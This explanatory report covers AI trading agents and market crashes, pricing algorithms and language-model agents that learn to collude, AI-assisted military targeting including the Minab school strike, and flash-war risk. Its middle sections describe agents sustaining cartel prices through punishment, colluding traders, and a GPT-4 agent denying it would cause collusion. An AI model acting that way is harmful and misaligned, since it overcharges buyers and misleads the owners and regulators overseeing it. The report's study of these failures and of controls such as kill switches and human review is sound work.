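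An exchange can cancel a trade because a trade is an entry in a record and both sides accept the exchange's authority to change it. Software failures are therefore unusually easy to undo in finance, unlike in war, where nobody can cancel a strike after it lands. The people running the exchanges also did not need the faulty programs to do their jobs. If Knight had run the only exchange, disconnecting it would have stopped everyone else from trading too.

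### Warnings about AI agents

The Bank of England, which oversees the stability of the UK's financial system, has been asking whether AI agents could make such failures larger. Its assessments are mostly warnings, not accounts of crashes that AI agents have caused. Commons reports in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, told MPs in October 2025 that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets.

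In *Agents of change*, a June speech, deputy governor Breeden (2026) said that trading firms still mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. She worried that agents responding similarly to the same trigger could amplify market swings, especially if their objectives had drifted from what their owners or the public wanted.

Agents could also do this without any drift. Suppose ten firms each run an agent that sells when prices fall, and each agent's selling turns a 1% fall into a further fall of 0.09%. A firm that tests its agent alone would expect a 1% fall to grow to about 1.1%. If all ten sell at once, a 1% fall causes a further fall of 0.9%, so k is 0.9 and the price falls by 10% in total. The Financial Policy Committee warned more generally in November that harm could arise even if each system worked as intended, according to Business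 Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

Traders who follow similar strategies can already amplify a fall in prices without AI. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) notes that hedge funds in many government bond markets borrow heavily and follow similar strategies. Market intelligence suggests that hedge funds helped to push up French government bond yields, which rise when bond prices fall, by cutting back their borrowing. The effect on other markets was limited. The report also cites recent incidents that illustrate how hard it is to align and control AI agents, individually and in groups, but its summary doesn't link them to a market crash.

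In a 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall discussed "deep trading agents", which would work semi-autonomously and which the firms using them would only partly understand. Such an agent might learn to amplify a shock because it profits from doing so, as Milliken (2024) reports in *Bank of England policymaker sees risk AI traders may stoke shocks*. The fund company's algorithm in 2010 made the fall worse without gaining from it, so its owner had every reason to change it, but the owner of an agent that profits from a shock might not. In November 2026 Hall warned that trading agents could amplify volatility, threaten the supply of liquidity and collude, according to Jakubowski (2026) in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*.

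According to Central Banking, a European Central Bank paper found that two kinds of AI trader amplify market distress. One kind used language models and the other used Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most. The Bank of England is running simulations with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements, in a project called Logos, to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding. The simulations can reveal how a crash might start, but the likelihood of one also depends on how many firms use such agents and what limits they set.

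So far, few firms give agents much freedom. Business Quarter reports that in a survey the Bank and the FCA published in October 2026, 80% of the financial firms that completed the full questionnaire used agents to support decisions that people still controlled. Fewer used agents that could act within set restrictions (46%), agents with "conditional autonomy" (22%) or agents with broad autonomy (2%). The survey covers finance generally, so the figures don't show how much trading is done by agents.

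Breeden doubts that people can realistically approve everything agents do. She suggests exploring whether markets need guardrails similar to circuit breakers, or "kill switches" that would limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. The five-second pause in 2010 is a good precedent, because people had decided in advance when trading should stop and a machine stopped it. A switch that an official had to press would have been too slow for the worst 15 seconds of the flash crash, but it would still be useful against a failure like Knight's.

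Share trading can usually stop for 15 minutes without much harm, but freezing bank accounts is harder. The Financial Policy Committee also warned that autonomous systems could move deposits faster, leaving banks and regulators less time to respond. If thousands of agents moved their owners' savings out of a bank at once, a regulator could block withdrawals, but that would also stop people from paying their bills. Customers of other banks might then rush to withdraw their money before their accounts were blocked too, much as Chinese investors rushed to sell before their market closed.

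## Do pricing and trading systems learn to collude without being told to?

Unlike Knight Capital, which lost money when its software failed, sellers have no financial reason to correct pricing software that learns to keep prices high alongside their rivals' software. This is algorithmic collusion, in which software reaches prices or trading behaviour less competitive than rivalry would produce, without an explicit human agreement. Researchers have produced it many times in simulations and have found signs of it at German petrol stations. They disagree about how often the software has learned to collude and how often it has failed to learn to compete.

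### How rivals can keep prices high without talking

Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. Each earns €100 an hour when both charge a high price and €60 when both charge a competitive one. A station that undercuts the other earns €150 an hour until the other responds with a day-long price war.

If the other station checks prices once a day, undercutting brings in an extra €50 × 24 = €1,200 before the price war starts. The war then costs the undercutter €40 × 24 = €960, leaving it €240 ahead. If the other station has software that checks prices every hour, undercutting brings in only €50 and the war still costs €960, so the station earns more by not undercutting.

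The two stations can keep prices high without communicating if each learns that price cuts lead to price wars. Two firms could keep reviewing their AI's decisions year after year for the same reason, but that cooperation protects the public, whereas collusion on price makes customers pay more. Clark and Ershov (2023) point out in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* that software can make collusion easier because it detects undercutting quickly and responds before the price cut has earned much.

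High prices alone don't prove collusion, since the sellers may not have discovered that a lower price would earn more. Many economists therefore reserve the word "collusion" for high prices that rivals sustain through reward and punishment. A punishment here is any response that makes undercutting unprofitable, whether or not anyone intended it.

### Programs that learned to punish

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple programs could discover this for themselves. They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of estimates of the current and future profit from each possible price in each situation. Two programs sold competing products, and each chose from 15 prices. A situation was defined only by the two prices from the previous round, so each table covered 15 × 15 = 225 situations and held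 225 × 15 = 3,375 estimates.

After each round, a program updates its estimate for the price it has just charged:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

Here α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ sets the weight given to future profit. If a price cut earns a lot today but starts a price war, the low estimates for the war gradually lower the estimate for the cut. The programs began by choosing prices at random and experimented less over time. They had no information about the market, were not told to collude and could not communicate.

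Calvano and colleagues measured the result with a profit index:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Competitive profit is what each firm earns when neither could gain today by changing its own price. Monopoly profit is what each earns when both charge the prices that maximise their combined profit. An index of 0 means ordinary competition, and 1 means a perfect cartel. The programs scored 0.85 in the main experiment and between 0.7 and 0.9 across a wide range of learning settings. The index fell to 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four.

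To find out why prices stayed high, the researchers forced one program to undercut the other for a single round. In a common case, both had been charging 1.78, between the competitive price of about 1.47 and the monopoly price of about 1.92. The other program cut its price to about 1.54 in response. Both then raised their prices again, usually within five to seven rounds. Undercutting was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and reduced the undercutter's profits by 3–4% on average, with later profits counting for less.

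The programs also competed when punishment could not work. Without memory of past prices, they made only modest extra profits. When they gave much less weight to future profits (δ = 0.35), the index fell to 0.16. This is good evidence that punishment kept prices high in the main experiment, because programs that were just bad at learning should have kept prices high in these conditions too.

### Petrol stations in Germany

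Sellers rarely reveal what software they use. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) got around this by studying German petrol stations, which must report every price change to the authorities as it happens. Pricing software became widely available in Germany in 2017, and many stations adopted a product from one company, a2i Systems (Harrington, 2024).

The researchers looked for stations whose pricing had changed abruptly in ways that pricing software would explain, such as more frequent price changes or faster reactions to a rival. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures shifted within four weeks. About 30% of stations qualified in the 2021 draft. Clark and Ershov report that the share fell to about 20% after the researchers changed the measures, adding reactions to oil prices and local weather. In both versions most of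 the shifts came in mid-2017, which suggests that the method was detecting the new software.

Stations that adopt software may also have better managers, who would raise profits anyway. To separate the two effects, the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software, because a push from headquarters to adopt it shouldn't depend on any one station's manager.

They then compared how much adoption raised margins, the gap between retail and wholesale prices. In the 2021 draft, margins did not change significantly at stations with no competitor in their postcode, and those stations' highest prices fell. In areas with two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted, but rose by about 38%, or 3.2 cents a litre, if both did. The published version, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), found that margins in areas with three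 stations also rose only if all three adopted.

If the software had only helped stations predict demand, it should have helped local monopolies as well. The timing also fits learned collusion, since margins began to rise about a year after both stations in an area had adopted the software. By then, a station was more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match a price rise.

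The study is strong evidence that margins rose where all the rivals used software, but weaker evidence of how this happened. The researchers never saw the programs, and they know of no direct evidence that any station or software company behaved anticompetitively. They also couldn't tell whether neighbouring stations used the same product. If the stations did, the vendor's design might have raised prices without the programs learning anything about each other. Fast price matching can also discourage price cuts without any learned strategy.

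### Language models that set prices

Few firms would let a Q-learning program set real prices while it learned from scratch, but a language model can start immediately. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Each agent was given the recent prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for its next round. Its instructions made long-run profit the top priority and didn't mention collusion or retaliation.

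Prices quickly rose above the competitive level, and how far depended on a few lines in the instructions. One version repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, and the other pointed out that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. The first led to higher prices and near-monopoly profits. When asked, the agents given the first version agreed that lower prices usually sell more, so ignorance of this doesn't explain their higher prices.

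When the researchers also replaced some of the agents' notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, prices rose by about 5% of the monopoly mark-up. Notes about undercutting lowered prices by about as much. The text about price wars therefore had a small effect on what the agents did.

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the instructions that had produced the higher prices. Average profit was 27.19, compared with 22.29 under competition and 33.75 under monopoly, so the profit index was

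Δ = (27.19 − 22.29) ÷ (33.75 − 22.29) = 4.90 ÷ 11.46 ≈ 0.43.

The average price was 1.79, about 71% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. If both firms had charged that price in every round, the index would have been about 0.89. The actual index was lower, probably because prices differed between firms and between runs. Buyers can therefore pay nearly cartel prices while the sellers gain much less than a cartel would.

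### Traders that hold back

Traders can collude by trading less. Suppose several funds know that a share is worth more than its price. If they all buy heavily, the price soon rises and their profit disappears. If they all buy cautiously, they make more profit at the expense of whoever sells to them, and the price stays too low for longer.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated trading by Q-learning programs and found that the programs could learn to collude in two ways. In one, which arose when there was little random trading by others and prices reflected information poorly, the programs learned to punish one another. If the price moved too far from its expected level, they all traded aggressively for a while, which cut everyone's profits.

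In other markets, the programs earned extra profits without punishing anyone, through what Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity". If a program loses money on a large order because of unlucky random trades, it stops placing large orders and never gets the results that would show they are profitable on average. Good luck has no such lasting effect, because the program keeps placing the order until its results average out. Large orders have more variable results, so the programs tend to abandon them and trade too cautiously.

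Brown (2025) objects in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* that collusion means a secret agreement, and Dou and colleagues themselves say there was no agreement, communication or intent. Brown is right about the ordinary meaning of the word, and the distinction matters in court, but the label doesn't change how much the investors on the other side of these trades lose.

### Collusion or failed learning?

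Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, designed a test to tell the two apart in both language models and Q-learning programs. They copy a running market, force one agent in the copy to cut its price for one round, and compare its rival's next price with the rival's price in the original market. A firm that maximised only its current profit would still lower its price by 29% to 44% of the forced cut, so only a larger response counts as punishment.

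| Pricing agents | Profit index | Share of the price cut that the rival follows | Does undercutting pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning programs | 0.86 | 130% | No |
| Small language model trained against a rival that copied its last price | 0.96 | 0% | Yes |
| Small language model trained against a rival that undercut it | 0.96 | 100% | No |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.27 | 101% | Unclear |

The two small models earned the same profits when each played against a copy of itself, so the profit index doesn't distinguish between them. But only the model trained against an undercutter had learned to punish, and it did so in only four of nine training runs. In trading, Q-learning programs closed 86% of the gap between competitive and cartel behaviour, yet their rivals never reacted to aggressive trading, and trading aggressively would have been profitable. That supports the "artificial stupidity" explanation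 for noisy markets.

GPT-5.2 was the only one of nine language models that punished price cuts without special training or instructions. Only two of its eight sessions looked like a cartel, and its average price was above the monopoly level, which is higher than the price that maximises the sellers' combined profit. Some other models changed their behaviour when the researchers multiplied all the prices by ten, which should make no difference. Most of the agents that wrote about price wars never started one, so an agent's notes are not a reliable guide to whether it will punish a price cut. In the trading market, GPT-5.5 traded at about the competitive level.

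High prices have therefore persisted from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, but collusion in the strict sense has appeared much less consistently. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 are older than GPT-6 Astra, so these results may not hold for the newest systems.

Buyers pay too much in either case, but the remedy differs. If programs keep prices high by mistake, a firm with a better program can undercut them and profit, so competition may solve the problem. Dou and colleagues reply that traders would avoid better algorithms, because rivals would copy them until nobody made much money. That seems to overestimate traders' restraint, since the first to switch would profit until the others caught up. In Fish and colleagues' experiment, an agent whose instructions mentioned undercutting earned more than a rival whose instructions didn't. But when both agents had those instructions, prices still stayed above the competitive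 level, so competition between better-informed agents may solve only part of the problem.

### Would it happen in a real market?

With middling settings, Calvano and colleagues' programs needed about 850,000 rounds to settle on stable strategies, or about eight years at five minutes a round. But the programs began to raise profits well before then, and firms could train them in simulations first. When the researchers paired trained programs with new partners, the index fell from 0.85 to about 0.2, but the programs settled again in less than a tenth of the original time. Language models largely avoid this delay, since GPT-4 needed fewer than 300 rounds.

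The simulated markets are also much simpler than real ones. Calvano and colleagues tried making theirs more realistic, and their result weakened most when a competitor entered and left at random. The index then fell below 0.6, and undercutting was often profitable. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, a 2026 simulation study, found that programs bidding to supply power could keep profits above the competitive level, particularly when the network limited how much power could flow. The paper presents this as a warning, not as conclusive evidence. The German study is more persuasive on this point because it used real prices, though petrol stations are unusually easy for rivals to monitor.

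Most of the experiments also pair a program with a copy of itself. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that when Q-learning programs faced language models, prices stayed near competitive levels for 1,000 rounds because neither could interpret the other's pricing patterns. Collusion between language models also weakened as more of them competed, and was low with five. A variety of programs could therefore protect customers, but firms may well buy the same few products. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that markets can cope with naive traders if their mistakes are independent, but traders using the same model may all make the same mistake.

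### What the law can reach

Competition law in most countries targets agreements. Managers who agree to fix prices break the law whether or not they use software to do it. But Clark and Ershov conclude that in most jurisdictions, a firm can legally adopt pricing software on its own, even if the software then learns to keep prices high alongside a rival's software. Courts look for communication between competitors because high prices can have innocent causes, and nobody can inspect the pricing rule in a manager's head.

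Most of the recent cases and laws concern rivals that share software. By 2023, tenants had brought more than 20 lawsuits against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. In November 2025, the US Justice Department proposed a settlement that would stop RealPage from using competitors' current private data to set rents. In August 2025, a US appeals court ruled in a case about Las Vegas hotels that competitors do not restrain trade merely by each choosing the same pricing software. A California law that took effect in January 2026 forbids firms from using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or from coercing others into following its prices. New York has banned landlords from using software that coordinates rents. None of these cases or laws clearly covers two separate programs that learn from each other's public prices, as the programs in the simulations did.

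Authorities may still expect firms to understand their software. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." But a merchant who tries to comply could easily be misled. When the researchers asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a seller to collude, it said it would not.

Investigators can test software in ways they could never test a manager. Calvano and colleagues suggest that courts could demand a firm's program and run it in a simulated market. Tran and Yu's forced price cut shows how such a test might work. For a language model, investigators would also need the firm's exact instructions, since a few lines can change the prices it sets. Deciding what to forbid would be harder. The German stations may have discouraged competition by matching rivals' price cuts, but competitive shops also match price cuts.

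### Who could switch it off?

A station owner whose software has learned to collude has not lost control of it in any ordinary sense, because the owner wanted profit and is getting more of it. Margins in areas with two stations did not rise when only one used the software, so a single owner might be able to end the high prices by going back to setting them by hand. But that owner would give up the extra profit, and may not know where it comes from.

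Drivers in areas where both stations had adopted pricing software paid about 4 cents more per litre, or €2 for a 50-litre tank. Few people would investigate a loss that small, so drivers depend on the authorities to act for them. German officials can already see every price change as it happens, so faster data would not solve their problem. They may not be able to tell whether a high price comes from collusion, and they may have no legal power to act if it does.

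This loss of control could last for years, but it is reversible, although the drivers are unlikely to get their money back. Lawmakers can change the rules, and petrol stations can still set their own prices, unlike the supermarket chain that dismissed its buyers.

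## Do people still decide when software selects military targets?

Armed forces that use software to find targets usually want a person to approve each strike. Palantir, the American company behind the US military's main targeting software, told the BBC that a human makes the final decision, according to *Palantir says militaries own AI targeting calls*. It is less clear how much that person decides. That depends on how long they have to consider the strike and whether they can learn anything about the target beyond what the software shows them.

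### From sensor to strike

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a US military strategy with three pillars, "sense", "make sense" and "act". Satellites, drones and intercepted messages supply the data. Analysts look for something worth attacking, work out exactly where it is and check that it is what it appears to be. Planners then choose a weapon and estimate how many civilians it might kill, a commander approves the strike, and a crew fires. Afterwards, analysts study what the weapon hit, which completes the control loop.

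AI is used mainly at the "make sense" stage. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines data from more than 150 sources and has over 20,000 users, according to Dataconomy. It identifies and ranks possible targets. Maven is a narrow system, but the Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports that it also contained Claude, Anthropic's general language model, during the 2026 campaign against Iran. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* reports that Claude helps pick out points of interest for intelligence officers but doesn't create targets directly.

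Software can also take over the steps after approval, which Palantir's representatives discussed with Rozouvan in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*. Once an operator approves a target, the system connects the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier approved the target on a phone or tablet.

People can oversee a strike in several ways, which differ in what happens if they do nothing.

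| The person's role | If the person does nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Must approve each strike | The weapon doesn't fire | A commander working through Maven's list |
| Can veto a strike | The weapon fires | An air-defence battery in automatic mode |
| Sets limits beforehand | The weapon attacks whatever fits the limits | A drone that circles an area and dives at any enemy radar it detects |

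If a strike requires approval, it won't go ahead just because an officer was distracted. But an officer who approves hundreds of targets a day and almost never refuses one has little more influence than one who can only veto strikes. A person who sets tight limits in advance may have more control than either. For example, a ship's captain who lets a gun fire automatically for ten minutes, and only at fast objects coming straight at the ship, has ruled out most mistakes before the gun fires.

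### A target every 86 seconds

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to the Washington Institute. The first day's pace was about one target every 86 seconds. If a hypothetical 50 teams had worked in parallel around the clock, each would have had about 72 minutes per target. Over the 38 days, the average was about one target every four minutes, which would have given each team about three and a half hours per target.

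These sums don't show how long anyone spent on a target, because much of the work came earlier. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI* reports that officials had been developing possible targets in Iran for several years and reportedly added hundreds more in the weeks before the attack. A planner with a year to prepare can study a building thoroughly, but the building can change in that time, so somebody has to check it again shortly before the strike. The pace of the campaign limits the time for that check.

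Striking targets at a faster pace can let more mistakes through, even if the software stays equally accurate. Suppose 1% of the targets it proposes are wrong and reviewers catch 80% of those. Out of 1,000 proposed targets, two mistakes get through. If commanders use the software to propose 10,000 targets instead, and hurried reviewers catch only 20% of the mistakes, 80 get through.

### The case for speed

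Armed forces have good reasons to want speed. A mobile missile launcher may drive away while analysts are still discussing it, and its missiles may later kill people. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which ran the campaign, said AI had reduced work that used to take hours or days to seconds. Speed also protects aircrews, who need to know about a missile site before they fly over it. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads the Air Force's special operations, said AI had cut the time threat intelligence takes to reach a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

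The cockpit warnings are the most convincing part of this case, partly because a false one does little harm. The pilot turns away unnecessarily, whereas a wrongly chosen target may be full of people. The argument about launchers is also good, but it applies only to targets that move. A building will still be there in an hour, so someone has time to check a new photograph first.

Steven Feldstein, a former US official quoted in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), says that militaries mostly use AI targeting systems to generate as many high-value targets as possible. AI could instead make targeting more careful if analysts spent the time it saves on extra checks. Feldstein thinks leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. The number of targets struck was a poor measure of success in the war. In July, Cooper reportedly told Washington that the list of targets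 was mostly exhausted, yet in late November Iran was still attacking US forces in the region.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, while children were inside. Iranian authorities first put the death toll at 168. In April, the local prosecutor revised it to 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers. By October, the monitoring group Airwars (2026) had identified at least 157 of those killed by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger.

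The school stood less than 100 yards from an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base and had once been inside the base's perimeter. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, which found that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. US targeting data still listed the school as part of a military site.

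The Pentagon has not published its findings, so most of what we know about the causes comes from officials who spoke to journalists anonymously. They agree that the intelligence was old, and they describe several points at which someone could have caught the mistake.

Intelligence officers should check old targeting data against recent images, according to the Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. Sources told CNN that military databases contained warnings that intelligence about possible targets in Iran was badly out of date. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says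 that a separate surveillance tool had detected the changes at the Minab school site, but the information never reached the main database.

In September, Bloomberg published a longer investigation that added reliance on AI to the causes of the strike. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises it. With Maven's help, staff did in minutes what had once taken hours, and some people at Central Command expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it didn't. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. It has since added a feature that looks for inconsistencies that human reviewers missed.

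Erfan's headline goes further than the findings it summarises, in which AI was one cause among several. The warnings that commanders bypassed were built into their targeting software. If CNN's sources are right, Minab was only partly a case of people trusting a machine too much, because they overrode a software warning to check at one important point.

The Pentagon had also removed many of the people who might have objected. According to Erfan's summary, it had cut about 90% of the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and the team at Central Command had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from that team reviewed the Minab site. The team's one remaining member would have had 86 seconds to review each of the first day's targets, even working all 24 hours.

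### Mistakes with and without AI

People also choose the wrong targets without AI. On 3 July 1988, the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew mistook the airliner for a fighter jet. They had about seven minutes between its take-off and the decision to fire. Members of the crew reported that the aircraft was descending towards them. The ship's computers had correctly recorded that it was climbing, and the crew might not have fired if they had trusted that data more.

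During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, soldiers trusted targeting software too much, and the US Army's Patriot air-defence system twice shot down friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a Patriot battery's computer wrongly classified a British Tornado jet returning to base as a missile that homes in on radars. The crew fired, killing both airmen aboard. The British inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The Tornado's identification signal had probably failed as well. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have corrected the error as the aircraft's path changed.

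Ten days later, another Patriot mistook a US Navy jet for a ballistic missile and killed its pilot. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the crew readied their launchers without meaning to fire, but the battery was in automatic mode, so it fired. The crew thought the system needed their approval to fire, but they could only veto a launch.

The Patriot also had to distinguish a few enemy missiles from a very large number of friendly aircraft. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, counted nine ballistic missile attacks and about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft during the main fighting. If the software had recognised every missile and mistaken only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised nine correct alarms and about four false ones. A crew that fired at every alarm would therefore have been firing at friendly aircraft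 almost a third of the time, despite the software's 99.99% accuracy on those aircraft.

The *Vincennes* and Patriot crews had to decide within minutes because they believed they were about to come under attack. The officers who approved the school as a target were not under attack from it. They were rushing mainly to keep to their own campaign's schedule, which commanders could have changed.

### Twenty seconds for each person

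Israel has used AI for years to recommend targets. A system called Gospel suggests buildings, and one called Lavender suggests people. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that an AI system produced 100 targets a day in the 2021 war in Gaza, whereas people had once produced about 50 a year.

The most detailed account of Lavender is *'Lavender': The AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza* (2024), for which the journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said that early in the war that began in October 2023, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The army had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found the system was right about 90% of the time. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the target was a man.

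If the sample was representative, a list of 37,000 people would contain 3,700 mistakes. At 20 seconds each, one person could review the whole list in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. The officers who approved each target would notice if the system had wrongly marked a woman, but they would almost never notice if it had wrongly marked a man who had the same name as a militant or had inherited a militant's phone.

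The Israeli military disputes this account. It says that it doesn't use AI to identify militants, that Lavender is a database for comparing intelligence sources, and that analysts must independently verify each target. Outsiders can't check which description is right. Both could be partly true if the rules required independent checks and some officers skipped them.

### How often do people correct a machine?

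Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it adequately. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick asked 80 students to fly a simulated aircraft. All of them had accurate gauges, and half also had an automated aid that alerted them to problems and told them what to do. The aid was usually right. When it failed to mention a problem, students with the aid noticed the problem 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the gauges contradicted the aid's recommendation, students followed the aid about 65% of the time.

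A more recent experiment was closer to targeting. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook and colleagues briefly showed participants a series of pictures, each with a symbol marking it as enemy or civilian. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say whether it was an enemy or a civilian and decide whether to fire a drone missile. A robot then gave a random opinion. The researchers had warned participants that it could be wrong. When the robot disagreed, participants usually changed their minds (about two-thirds of the time in the first experiment). Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, which is what guessing would achieve.

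Participants in that study could not look at the picture's symbol again, so deferring to a second opinion was somewhat reasonable. An officer who sees only a summary of the intelligence is in a similar position. The Skitka study is more worrying because the students had the correct information in front of them the whole time.

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI. People who knew almost nothing about AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew more. This suggests that experience and training could reduce automation bias, though people who have taken only one short course might be the most likely to rely on AI too much.

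No real lives depended on these participants' decisions. Trained officers might check more carefully when people could die, but they may also be tired or frightened, as the *Vincennes* crew probably were, and they have a commander waiting for the next target. The experiments are good evidence that approval can fail as a safeguard, but they don't measure how often it fails in war.

### What the rules require

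Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

US policy doesn't require a person to approve every strike. The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before use. Some are exempt, including human-supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks. The directive doesn't specify how long a review should take or what the reviewer has to see.

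The directive also has little to do with a strike like the one on Minab. Maven recommends targets but isn't a weapon, and a missile that flies to coordinates an officer approved hasn't selected its target. So a strike can comply with the directive even if the officer only glanced at the target before approving it. The laws of war also require attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Amnesty International (2026) concluded that the United States broke these laws in Minab by failing to take all feasible precautions.

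Suppliers can add their own limits, which led to a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic in early 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which it thought today's models were too unreliable to run. On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. The Pentagon said that month that it would phase Claude out of Maven, according to *Palantir says militaries own AI targeting calls*. Claude was still in Maven when the war began on 28 February.

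Anthropic's limit wouldn't have prevented the Minab strike either, because people had approved the target. A supplier's limits also restrain a customer much less if the customer can buy from someone else. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that in June the government told a federal court it had used Grok, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, to enable strikes on Iran. This resembles the game between two firms, where a firm that keeps its safeguards loses business to one that doesn't.

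### Checking afterwards

Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a human or a machine decides. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that only copies existing work can make such errors faster. His argument makes sense for a campaign with thousands of targets, because even if nobody can examine each one for long, people can study the first mistakes and change the process before it produces more.

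The US military was slow to do this after Minab. A preliminary assessment found the United States at fault, and by 12 March the military had opened a formal investigation, according to Michigan Public (2026). The investigator gave findings to Central Command in April, and in May its chief said the inquiry was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). In October, *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (Common Dreams, 2026) described plans to withhold the report until after the 3 November midterm elections. The Pentagon had still not released it by 26 November, according to O'Connor.

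Cohen found that by early July nobody had ordered the last stage of the usual review, in which analysts examine all the relevant intelligence about a strike. One US official said the formal investigation replaced it, and attributed the further delay to failures that went back years and involved several layers of the system.

Unlike the deaths in Minab, the loss of control over targeting can be reversed. The Pentagon can update its databases and require a recent photograph of a building before anyone attacks it, without any advance in AI. Replacing the staff it cut would take longer, as replacing its buyers would for the supermarket chain. Commanders also need to know what went wrong, but in July, while US forces were still striking Iran, Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the people involved in the Minab strike had told investigators.

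## Could AI systems escalate a crisis into a war that no one wanted?

In the 2026 war with Iran, leaders decided to go to war, and software sped up the strikes. But automated systems on opposing sides could react to each other so quickly that fighting starts or spreads before any leader has decided that it should. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, calls this a "flash war", after stock market flash crashes like the one in 2010.

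### How a flash war could start

Scharre set out the argument in a December 2025 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours. The argument starts with machines that already fight without waiting for a human decision, such as air-defence batteries in automatic mode, which have existed since at least the 1980s. Scharre expects this kind of fighting to spread over several decades, until swarms of drones react to one another along a whole front. People would direct them roughly as a coach directs players from the sidelines.

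Competition pushes armed forces to let software act without human approval. Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors' machines made bad decisions but made them faster. A force that waits for human approval may lose its drones before it can use them, so commanders have a reason to let the software act even if they don't fully trust it.

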